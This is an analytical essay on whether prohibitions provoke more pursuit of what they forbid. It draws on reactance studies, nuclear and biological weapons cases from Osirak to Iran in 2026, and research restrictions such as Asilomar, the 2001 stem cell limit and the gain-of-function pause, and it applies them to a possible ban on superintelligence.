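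Between 2017 and 2023, support for plain tobacco packaging rose in the European Union member states that had introduced it. *Public support for standardised packaging and policy implementation* reports a relative increase of about 28% in those states and no clear change in the others. But support fell significantly in two of the states that had introduced it, so getting used to a law doesn't always make people like it.

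The two lines of research seem to disagree about how people would respond to a law that is certain to take effect next year. Laurin and colleagues would expect people to accept it, and Granulo and colleagues would expect them to be angry. Both could be right, because they make different comparisons. Laurin and colleagues compared people facing a law that was certain to take effect with people facing no law, while Granulo and colleagues compared a coming law with an existing one. People might resent a law less if it is certain to take effect than if it is uncertain, and less still after they have lived with it for a year.

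### How large the effect is

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 experimental studies from 2005 to 2024 that compared forceful messages with gentler ones. Forceful wording increased reactance, with an average correlation of 0.20. If all the readers were ranked by reactance and divided in half, about 60% of those who read the forceful version would be in the upper half, compared with 40% of those who read the gentle one. Reactance did not differ significantly between messages that described the gains from following the advice and those that described the losses from ignoring it.

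Forceful wording has a smaller effect on what people decide than on how angry they get. It correlated with anger at 0.21, and anger correlated with being persuaded at −0.23. If wording influenced people only by making them angry, its effect on persuasion would be about −0.05 (0.21 × −0.23). *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a separate meta-analysis of 35 studies, with 10,658 participants, also found only a weak link between reactance and persuasion, and that results varied widely between experiments.

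These figures measure reactions to wording, and mostly to advice that people were free to ignore. A law with penalties should increase reactance because it threatens freedom much more than a leaflet ordering people to stop smoking, but it also gives people reasons to comply that a leaflet doesn't. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives*, an account of Li and Shi's work, says that forceful language drives people "to do the exact opposite of what is requested". The correlations don't establish that, because someone whom a leaflet fails to persuade may carry on smoking as before without having been provoked. The university also reports stronger reactance to messages about habits, since people protect the freedoms they use regularly. This agrees with how frequent drivers responded in Laurin and colleagues' first experiment.

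Evidence about behaviour after a real law is rarer. *Surprise! When Regulations Backfire because of Politics* (Teymouri, 2021) describes a study by Caglar Irmak, Mitchel Murdock and Vamsi Kanuri of a new law against using phones while driving. They counted hourly visits to a telecommunications firm's website from each county for the 31 days before and after the law, and measured each county's politics by its 2016 presidential vote. They concluded that conservatives, but not liberals, used their phones more while driving after the law.

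If this is right, it is a real boomerang effect, but the evidence is indirect. Visits to one firm's website are only a rough measure of phone use while driving, and county voting results can't show which drivers used their phones. The three experiments that followed had fewer than 600 participants in total and mainly measured intentions and opinions. In one, more conservative participants became keener to buy unhealthy food when they read that the government was considering warning labels for it, but not when the proposal came from a company. Roddel (2020), in *When safety rules backfire*, quotes Kanuri as attributing the results to conservatives' "heightened feeling of threat to freedom" under government rules. People may therefore react as much to who is forbidding something as to what they lose.

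One group's defiance also doesn't mean that a ban has failed overall. *Arizona’s ‘no holding’ law cuts handheld calls but not other phone use* (2025), a report from the American road safety institute IIHS, used data from insurers' driving apps. Drivers spent 26% less time on handheld calls after Arizona made it illegal to hold a phone at the wheel, but the law had little effect on scrolling and other handling of phones. If some drivers called more out of defiance, others' compliance more than made up for it. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes could account for part of the fall. But it measures phone use directly, which website traffic doesn't.

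### AI researchers and companies

A ban on superintelligence would take away a freedom that most people never felt they had. But some staff at frontier AI companies have organised their careers around building it, so they resemble the frequent drivers more than the students who seldom drove. Reactance would probably be strongest in the people most able to act on it, though it wouldn't affect all of them. More than a thousand employees of these companies signed the July 2026 statement asking for the means to slow down, and people are less likely to resent a limit they asked for.

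The ban is also at the stage that seems to provoke the most resistance. The bills now before legislators might pass or fail, and nobody knows how well a government could enforce them. Laurin and colleagues would predict that this uncertainty makes researchers value the work more, and that many would accept a ban they thought inescapable. If so, weak enforcement would make evasion both easier and more tempting. But it is hard to make a ban quick and certain when it needs a slowly negotiated international agreement, or when the public is asked first.

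People may resist a ban while it is being debated without building faster. In the experiments, resistance mostly meant disapproving of the restriction or being angry at the government. An AI executive who feels the same way can lobby, sue or pay for advertisements against the bill, which leaves less money for chips. If Granulo and colleagues are right, much of the anger would also subside once the ban was in force. That is less reassuring for AI than for smoking, because a brief surge of effort could produce a system that would still exist after the anger subsided.

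Wanting something more also doesn't make a person able to build it. A household in Miami could buy phosphate detergent in the next county, but a researcher who wanted superintelligence more after a ban would still need thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity, and colleagues willing to take the same risk. The researcher's employer would have to pay for all this, and its investors and lawyers may not share the researcher's desire. A company already spending all the money it could raise could do little more, however angry a ban made its staff.

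The Miami results suggest a different danger, that researchers would come to despise the work they were still allowed to do. A ban's supporters hope that people who had been building superintelligence would turn to safety research or narrower systems. Some might do so grudgingly, or leave the field. Resentment can also spread to other rules. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) found that reactance to compulsory COVID-19 vaccination could make people less willing to get a flu vaccine or follow other precautions against COVID-19. AI companies that resented a ban might likewise cooperate less with voluntary safety measures, which would be harmful even if nobody worked any harder on superintelligence.

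A state's leaders and citizens can feel reactance on behalf of a group. Steindl and colleagues report that people from more collectivist cultures reacted more strongly than individualists when they saw someone else's freedom restricted, especially if that person belonged to their own group. They also found a forbidden option more appealing when outsiders had forbidden it. A ban imposed by foreigners might therefore cause more resentment than one that a country's own government had helped to write. However, the participants were individuals rating their own feelings, not governments deciding whether to fund a national programme.

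## How states respond to being denied weapons

Governments have used bombs, treaties and secrecy to keep weapons from other states. Iraq, the Soviet Union and Iran each seemed to want a weapon more after such attempts, and critics of prohibition can cite all three. Whether the attempts provoked these states depends on why their leaders acted and what they would have done anyway.

### Iraq after the bombing of Osirak

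On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. When Israel attacked, Iraq was already legally barred from acquiring nuclear weapons. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969, and all but five of the treaty's members promise not to acquire them.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, and without the reactor Iraq had to learn to enrich uranium. Even so, ten years after the attack Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

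Reiter reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack on Osiraq to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Saddam Hussein's words suggest that the attack was a motive for this expansion. He had imprisoned Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979, but brought him back in September 1981 to work on the programme and eventually run it. Saddam asked Jafar why Israel could have nuclear weapons when Iraq could not, said Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel, and set the goal of secretly building a bomb.

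The attack probably doesn't explain all of the growth. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, and the programme accelerated again after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Saddam had also shown interest in a bomb before the attack, saying publicly in 1975 that buying the French reactor was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, which contradicts Braut-Hegghammer's finding that no weapons programme existed before the attack. But his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist, and Reiter notes that a former weapons inspector who had worked with Hamza came to think Hamza exaggerated his experiences. The Arms Control Association cites Braut-Hegghammer's interviews with Jafar and other scientists, which describe a programme in "drift" just before the attack, with no consistent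 political direction. Saddam probably wanted a bomb before 1981, but he began a serious effort to build one only after the attack.

Without the attack, Iraq would have had a reactor poorly suited to making bombs. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg of plutonium. Estimates of how much the reactor could produce per year ranged from about 1 kg (the CIA) to 8 kg (the Israelis), and Iraq's own scientists expected about 2 kg. At those rates, producing 5 kg would have taken between eight months and five years, and Reiter thinks somebody would have noticed. French technicians worked at the site every day, and diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France also supplied the fuel and could have stopped supplying it.

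Defenders of the attack point out that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the US in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose account Reiter considers the best defence of the attack, argued that Iraq could not overcome the problems of enriching uranium. Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 in any case, because its scientists had not finished designing one. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for 1,000 more. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. The attack clearly increased Iraq's effort, but nobody can know whether it would have brought an Iraqi bomb closer or delayed it, because the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme first.

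Iraq also had to rely more on itself because France declined to rebuild the reactor. The Duelfer Report, the findings of American-led inspectors after the 2003 invasion, says that the reactor's destruction and Iraq's failure to replace it "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

The attack also made Iraq harder to monitor. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." International inspectors kept confirming that Osirak was in ruins while thousands of people worked on a bomb at sites the inspectors didn't know about. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their facilities.

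### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In April 1972, a few months after deciding to expand its biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. According to Leitenberg, the programme grew to include 40–50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight plants were ready to begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems.

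The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from 1928, but by the late 1960s it was so unproductive that the military considered closing it, according to a former Soviet scientist quoted in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Its sudden growth just as governments were negotiating a ban needs explaining, and the timing makes it look like a response to the ban.

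Zilinskas's explanation is mainly about scientists who wanted funding. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had both backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted the country to catch up in genetic engineering. According to a colleague who later defected, he wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging the state to use the new methods to make weapons. Ovchinnikov reportedly said the committee would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He found an ally in Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing programme.

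Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision:

- The Soviet Union had an old programme to build on.
- Its civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover.
- Leading scientists were lobbying for the work.
- The military habitually copied new Western technology.
- Planners thought the weapons could help in a war with the US or China.
- The government had a good chance of keeping them secret.

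He does not list the convention among the factors behind the expansion. In his account, it matters mainly because the Soviet government, having signed it, could no longer admit to having the weapons in order to deter anyone. The factors he does list would have existed without a treaty, so most of the expansion would probably have happened anyway. The case is much stronger evidence that states can violate a ban than that a ban can provoke them to pursue the prohibited weapons.

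A ban could still have made the weapons more attractive, because a state that cheats gains a larger advantage if its rivals disarm. Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners valued weapons that no other country knew about or could defend against. But the US announced in November 1969 that it would end its own programme, before any treaty required it to, so the Soviet Union would have had the chance to gain this advantage even without the convention.

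Soviet officials also suspected, or said they suspected, that the Americans were still making biological weapons. Leitenberg's evidence counts against the obvious explanation, that the suspicion came from false messages American agents sent to Moscow. The US stopped sending the messages by mid-1971, before the expansion was approved, and Soviet intelligence never found a site in the US where a secret programme could have been operating.

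Soviet suspicion didn't depend on those messages, however. In August 1967, while the American programme was still running, a secret Soviet decree had called for preparations to match it. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had to attend KGB briefings, where they were told that the US was still developing such weapons and that the Soviet Union must do the same. Zilinskas believes that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the claim about the US was false. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help the armed forces win funding. Some officials may have sincerely feared American cheating, while others used that fear to get money for a programme they already wanted.

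Inspections might have made both the suspicion and the violation harder to sustain. A British draft of the convention allowed inspectors to visit sites, but the US and the Soviet Union removed that provision from the final text. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet leadership as many as 15 times to end the programme, without success.

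### The silent physics journals

Secrecy can reveal that something is valuable, as it did in the history of the Soviet atomic bomb. In 1940, American physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a bomb possible, because they feared that the research would help Germany. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals in a university library for responses to his own work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

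Flerov was right, but his letter probably had only a small influence on Stalin's decision. By the autumn of 1941, months before Flerov wrote, Soviet spies had obtained the findings of a secret British report that concluded a uranium bomb was feasible, which was stronger evidence than a gap in the journals. The letter may have had some effect, since Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of wartime science, later recalled that it had helped persuade him to recommend new research. Stalin's government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. The project remained small until August 1945, when the US dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and Stalin made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority. He would almost certainly have wanted one after Hiroshima even without Flerov's letter.

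The journals were also silent because the Americans were building the weapon. A public ban that everyone obeyed might lead rivals to infer that the technology was powerful, but it would give them no reason to think that someone else was about to get it. If nobody could check that the others were obeying, though, a ban might produce the same silence as a secret project, and a suspicious scientist could wrongly conclude, as Flerov had rightly concluded, that another country was building the technology.

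### The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The overall record is a better guide to how states respond than a few famous cases. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, allows the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep theirs and forbids its other members to acquire any. In return, those members can obtain nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the civilian nuclear facilities of the members without weapons.

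In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. In 2017 the political scientist Philipp Bleek found that about 30 states had at least seriously considered such weapons, 17 had tried to build them and ten had succeeded. One of the ten, South Africa, built six bombs and later dismantled them. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya gave up before they had any.

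The treaty may not explain its members' restraint, because a state that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by promising not to build one. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But they compared members with non-members. If the treaty provoked some states outside it to try harder, that would widen the gap between the two groups and could look like successful restraint. Most states eventually joined, however, so the treaty would have to provoke the few that stayed out very strongly to cancel the restraint among the rest.

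Other studies find that a state's security matters a great deal to whether it seeks a bomb. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) that states with long-standing rivals and frequent military disputes were more likely to seek one. Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that states were less likely to seek one if a nuclear-armed ally had promised to defend them. Miller found that the threat of American sanctions also mattered.

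The ally that protected a state was often the one pressing it not to build nuclear weapons. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the US had withdrawn some of the troops who defended it against North Korea. The US then threatened to reconsider the whole alliance. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and soon abandoned its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, because it had more to lose by defying its ally than by complying. If prohibition provokes pursuit, South Korea should have been a likely case, since it had a strong reason to want a bomb and faced heavy foreign pressure not to build one.

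India is the best example of a state that resented the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It refused to sign because the treaty divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. In a 1998 essay defending India's nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called this division "nuclear apartheid". But this resentment can't have started India's pursuit of a bomb, which began before the NPT existed. India had lost a war to China in 1962, and its leaders authorised early work on a nuclear explosive after China's first nuclear test in 1964.

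International restrictions may have led India to test nuclear weapons sooner than it otherwise would have. India had exploded one device in 1974, which it described as peaceful. In 1995 the members of the NPT extended it indefinitely. The next year, the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which could not take effect until India and 43 other named states ratified it. Some Indian officials feared that they were losing their last chance to test, and India tested five devices in May 1998. But the party that won India's election that spring had long wanted nuclear weapons, and Pakistan had just tested a new missile, so India might have tested then anyway.

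More than 180 states have accepted the unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India rejected. Those terms give a government a good argument for defiance, but very few of these states have tried to build a bomb.

### Iran after the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Iran is a member of the NPT and has long denied wanting a bomb. Its supreme leader Ali Khamenei declared nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam. In 2015 Iran agreed with the US and other powers to limit its uranium enrichment to 3.67%, far below the 90% needed for a bomb. President Trump withdrew the US from that agreement in 2018. *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) says he did so despite strong evidence that Iran was complying. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted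 nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

Israel and the US bombed Iran's main enrichment plants that month. They attacked the country again on February 28, 2026, and killed Khamenei. The war has continued at a lower intensity despite a ceasefire.

Open support for a bomb has since moved from the fringe of Iranian politics into the mainstream, according to Vanguardia's *Irán debate su doctrina nuclear tras dos guerras con EU e Israel*. Mohammad Ali Shabani, an analyst it quotes, says that Khamenei's policy of staying close to a bomb without building one made Iran suffer the consequences of a weapon it didn't have. President Trump helped to make the same case in September, when he said that if Iran had a nuclear weapon, he would be phoning its leader to ask what he could do for him instead of bombing the country.

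In March, members of Iran's parliament introduced a bill to leave the NPT, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026) reports that on November 12 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called a review of NPT membership and military doctrine an "unavoidable necessity". The Assembly cited repeated threats against Iran and its nuclear facilities, according to Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*.

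Iran's government has not announced a decision to build a bomb. On December 5 the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that whether to change nuclear doctrine was now a "legitimate question", according to The National's *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (2026). ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026) reports that in the same speech he said nothing had changed yet and Iran was not considering leaving the NPT. He blamed the debate on the attacks, but he has an interest in saying so, because the prospect of an Iranian bomb may make Iran's enemies more willing to negotiate. President Masoud Pezeshkian still supports a peaceful programme, according to UA.News' *More officials in Iran support revising nuclear doctrine*.

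The available evidence about Iran's actions is more reassuring than its politicians' speeches. The Straits Times' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* reports that in March 2026 American intelligence had seen no effort to restore enrichment after the 2025 attacks. Mediafax's *Serviciile de informații SUA* reports that before the June 2025 attacks, the American estimate was that Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb if it chose to. The attacks lengthened that estimate to between nine months and a year, and the first two months of the 2026 war did not change it. Experts said Iran's remaining stock of highly enriched uranium was crucial to any timetable.

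However, outsiders can't be sure what Iran is doing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had seen no sign of Iran repairing its bombed facilities but could not confirm that its nuclear work was peaceful. Iran refuses to let inspectors into those facilities until the war ends permanently and the US meets its conditions. According to The Times of Israel, the IAEA doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Iraq left its bombed reactor in ruins while it built a weapons programme elsewhere, so inactivity at the known sites is only weak evidence that Iran has not started one.

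Messmer predicted before the attacks that a strike would strengthen Iranians who wanted a bomb, and this seems to have happened. She also expected Iran's scientists to rebuild the programme fairly quickly, and there is no public evidence that they have. If it had not been attacked, Iran might have stayed close to a bomb without building one, as it had for several years. It is too early to say whether the attacks will make an Iranian bomb more likely, because that depends on a decision Iran's leaders may not have made and on uranium that inspectors can't find.

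### Which conditions went with provocation

Six cases can't show which condition causes provocation, particularly when several conditions occur together. They can rule out some simple explanations.

| Case | Terms of the restriction | Outside checks | Armed attack to stop the programme | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Unequal | Declared sites only | Yes | Much greater effort, by a slower route |
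| Soviet biological weapons, 1971–72 | Equal | None | No | Great expansion, mostly for other reasons |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1942 | No agreement, only secrecy | None | No | Small project, mainly because of spies' reports |
| South Korea, 1970s | Unequal | Inspections and American pressure | No | Gave up its programme |
| India, 1990s | Unequal, and India refused to join | Very limited | No | Possibly earlier tests |
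| Iran, 2025–26 | Unequal | Mostly ended after the attacks | Yes | More support for a bomb, no confirmed programme |

All six governments already feared a foreign enemy. Such fear gives a state a reason to want a weapon, but it can't be enough to make a restriction backfire, since South Korea stopped pursuing one. South Korea had a powerful ally that could reduce its fear and also threaten to leave. Iraq and Iran had no comparable protector when their enemies attacked them.

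Unequal terms don't explain much either. Most members of the NPT accept them, while the Biological Weapons Convention binds everyone equally and the Soviet Union still violated it on an enormous scale. Inequality may matter more when a state's main enemy has the forbidden weapon. Saddam complained to Jafar about Israel, which had never signed the NPT, rather than about the five states that the treaty favours.

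A lack of inspections mainly makes cheating easier rather than making states want to cheat, but it can also feed the fear that others are cheating. The KGB could tell Soviet scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons partly because the convention gave nobody the right to inspect. Inspections also have to reach undeclared sites. Iraq hid its programme from inspectors who regularly visited the country.

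Armed attack is the condition most closely connected with provocation. Iraq had belonged to the NPT for 12 years without organising a serious weapons programme when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and it began one soon afterwards. Iranian politicians who now want a bomb give the attacks on their country as the reason. These are only two cases, however, and Syria seems to have responded differently. Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in 2007, and no evidence has emerged that Syria tried to replace it. Syria may have been less able to start again, since it was poorer than Iraq, had relied on North Korean help, and was in a civil war within four years. Iraq had oil money and thousands of scientists. Iran also has the scientists, and probably still has its enriched uranium.

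## What happened when research was restricted

Limits on research mostly restrain laboratories and their funders, who have less reason to fear an enemy than Iraq or Iran had. Many of the limits are also mild. Scientists agree among themselves to stop, or a government stops funding work that remains legal. Outright bans are rarer, but some countries ban embryonic stem cell research, and many more forbid cloning a person or editing a baby's genes.

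### The recombinant DNA halt of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different species. Some feared that a harmless microbe with new genes might cause cancer or resist antibiotics. The biochemist Paul Berg, who had made the first such molecules, put off further experiments with them after a colleague warned that the molecules might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. Many protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the halt.

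About 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists attended the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most participants agreed that the work should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued these rules in July 1976. They required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The riskiest experiments needed airlocks and protective clothing, and some had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could amend the rules as researchers gained experience, which within a few years showed that the dangers were minimal.

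The National Library of Medicine concludes that the halt slowed progress only briefly. Nobody can know what would have happened without it, but there is no sign that it made anyone work harder on the forbidden experiments. Scientists who expected the restriction to end soon seem to have been willing to wait, although Laurin and colleagues would have expected a temporary restriction like this one to provoke more resistance than a permanent one.

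Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, attributes the success partly to the fact that the researchers with the most to lose raised the alarm and asked for the halt themselves, which won them public trust. They wanted to settle the rules before somebody else did, and they acted before a permanent opposition had formed. Berg doubts that the same approach would work for embryonic stem cells or inherited genetic changes, because safety rules cannot settle the religious and ethical disagreements about them.

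The claim that everyone complied can only be about open science. The Soviet Union was expanding its secret biological weapons programme at the time, and the programme's backers wanted to use genetic engineering. Nobody at Asilomar could have known whether the programme's scientists had complied.

### The stem cell funding limit of 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them involves destroying embryos. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines (colonies of cells that keep renewing themselves) that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. The limit lasted until March 2009. Bush's policy was also the first under which the federal government paid for this research, since the Clinton administration had invited proposals but made no grants.

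Researchers who used both kinds of money had to run physically separate laboratories. Some cut back their work, including Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who was quoted in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* as saying, "I'm limiting my effort in this field." Others found donors; Scientific American's *The California Gambit* reports that the University of California at San Francisco started a programme in 2002 with $5 million from Andy Grove, a former chairman of Intel.

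California's voters went much further. Acosta and Golub (2016), in *The New Federalism*, trace their decision to a group of wealthy parents of children with type 1 diabetes, several of them film producers. A 2002 Senate bill that would have made human cloning a crime, even to obtain cells for research, first mobilised these parents. The bill never came to a vote, but the parents concluded that the federal government would not help them while Bush was president, so they took the issue to California's voters.

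In November 2004 California voters approved Proposition 71 by 59% to 41%. It provided $3 billion for stem cell research and amended the state constitution to establish a right to conduct that research. California planned to spend the money over ten years, according to *Research Funding via Direct Democracy* in Issues in Science and Technology. That is about $300 million a year, whereas the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because California's money could also go to research on other kinds of stem cells, on which the federal government spent far more.

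This is a clear case of provocation. *Human embryonic stem cell research and Proposition 71* (2016) describes the measure as a response to Bush's limit and as the most expansive medical research programme an American state had ever funded. The campaigners' own reasons support that account, and a state with a severe budget crisis seems unlikely to have borrowed $3 billion for this research if federal money had been freely available. But the campaign's success also depended on money and persuasion. Supporters spent about $37.5 million and promised cures and economic growth, while opponents raised less than $600,000.

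### What the limit did to stem cell research

A burst of new funding doesn't show that total research increased. Furman, Murray and Stern estimated in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) what American scientists would have published without the limit. They counted later papers citing 16 early works on human embryonic stem cells and compared them with papers citing 51 early works on RNA interference. This gene-silencing method became prominent at about the same time and faced no such limit. If American work lagged behind foreign work by more in stem cells than in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

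By this measure, American follow-on work was about 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. The recovery began before much state money had arrived, so California's vote can't explain how it started. Scientists at elite universities recovered almost completely, and those who worked with foreign partners had a smaller decline. Furman and colleagues think the elite universities found other funders more easily than weaker ones did.

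*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) covered a longer period, examining 1,847 papers published up to 2010, and found no significant effect on total American output. The two findings are compatible, because both teams saw a lag followed by a recovery. Researchers worldwide published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after the field's first major study in 1998, so a shortfall in those years hardly affects the decade's total.

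Research shifted between states after 2005, with publications rising steeply in those that funded it early and falling in those that never did. Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states* reports that by 2012–13 Californian authors contributed to 42% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells but only 18% of those on cancer. More than half of the Californian stem cell papers acknowledged state funding. Some of this must be displacement from other states, but not necessarily all. Aaron Levine, who worked on that study, had earlier said that the state programmes undoubtedly "drew a lot of scientists into the field", according to *California funds the most stem cell research not eligible for federal funding*, a blog post by CIRM, the agency that distributes California's money.

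American restraint also encouraged some foreign competitors. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people said that the reluctance of countries such as the US gave them a real chance to make a difference in the field. They were attracted to the research because a strong competitor was holding back, not because somebody had forbidden it.

*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an essay published in The Scientist at the time, argued that the limit had increased stem cell funding and research worldwide. That may be true of funding, but the evidence is weaker for research. Furman and colleagues found no significant difference between the worldwide growth of follow-on work on embryonic stem cells and the growth of their comparison field. The limit provoked people to spend money, but much of that money replaced what the federal government might have provided.

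The outcome was different in countries that actually prohibited research. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, as constrained. Such countries typically banned embryonic stem cell research but allowed work on other stem cells. The table gives each group's share of the world's papers up to 2010.

| Authors' countries | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
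|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The constrained countries' share of embryonic stem cell papers was less than half their share in either of the other fields. Some of the gap may reflect public attitudes rather than the law, since a country where many people object to destroying embryos probably has fewer scientists who want to do it. But there is no sign that forbidding the research made these countries' scientists pursue it harder. Some scientists shifted to another method, which a ban's supporters would welcome. Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University, who was uneasy about destroying embryos, showed in 2006 that ordinary mouse cells could be turned back into something like embryonic stem cells, and did the same with human cells a year later.

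### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other organism to give it new abilities. In the controversial kind, researchers make a dangerous virus more harmful or contagious to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, then extended the halt to a year. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that the researchers ended the halt themselves once governments had begun to write rules.

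In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories involving anthrax, smallpox and bird flu, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals. Agencies could still fund work urgently needed for public health or national security. The NIH initially identified 18 affected projects, according to ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department. The pause lasted more than three years, until the NIH lifted it in December 2017 with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*.

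Scientists resented this pause more than the one they had chosen. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the ferret experiments, already had government approval for more of them. "We will never be able to satisfy critics who call for 'zero risk,'" he told NPR (2014). But he said he would stop, and he asked the NIH which of his other projects the pause covered. According to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the money for two of the paused projects went to other research within the same grants, and the paused experiments got funding again only in 2019, after a review had added conditions. Reviewers refused to fund the enhanced-virus work in two later proposals, from 2019 and 2024.

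These records cover individual projects, so they can't show whether such research declined overall. Epstein was surprised that only four projects went through the review in seven years. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic viruses. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the work escaped review. If it escaped, that would be a serious failure of oversight, but it wouldn't mean the pause had led anyone to do more of this research.

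The dispute over the Wuhan Institute of Virology is also mainly about what the rules covered. With NIH money, researchers there combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and tested the resulting viruses in mice. The NIH decided that the work fell outside the pause, and critics disagreed. The work would count as displacement only if it went to Wuhan because of the pause, and a disagreement over definitions doesn't show that. No definitive evidence shows whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory or a market, and the NIH says the viruses in this project were too different from the pandemic virus to have produced it.

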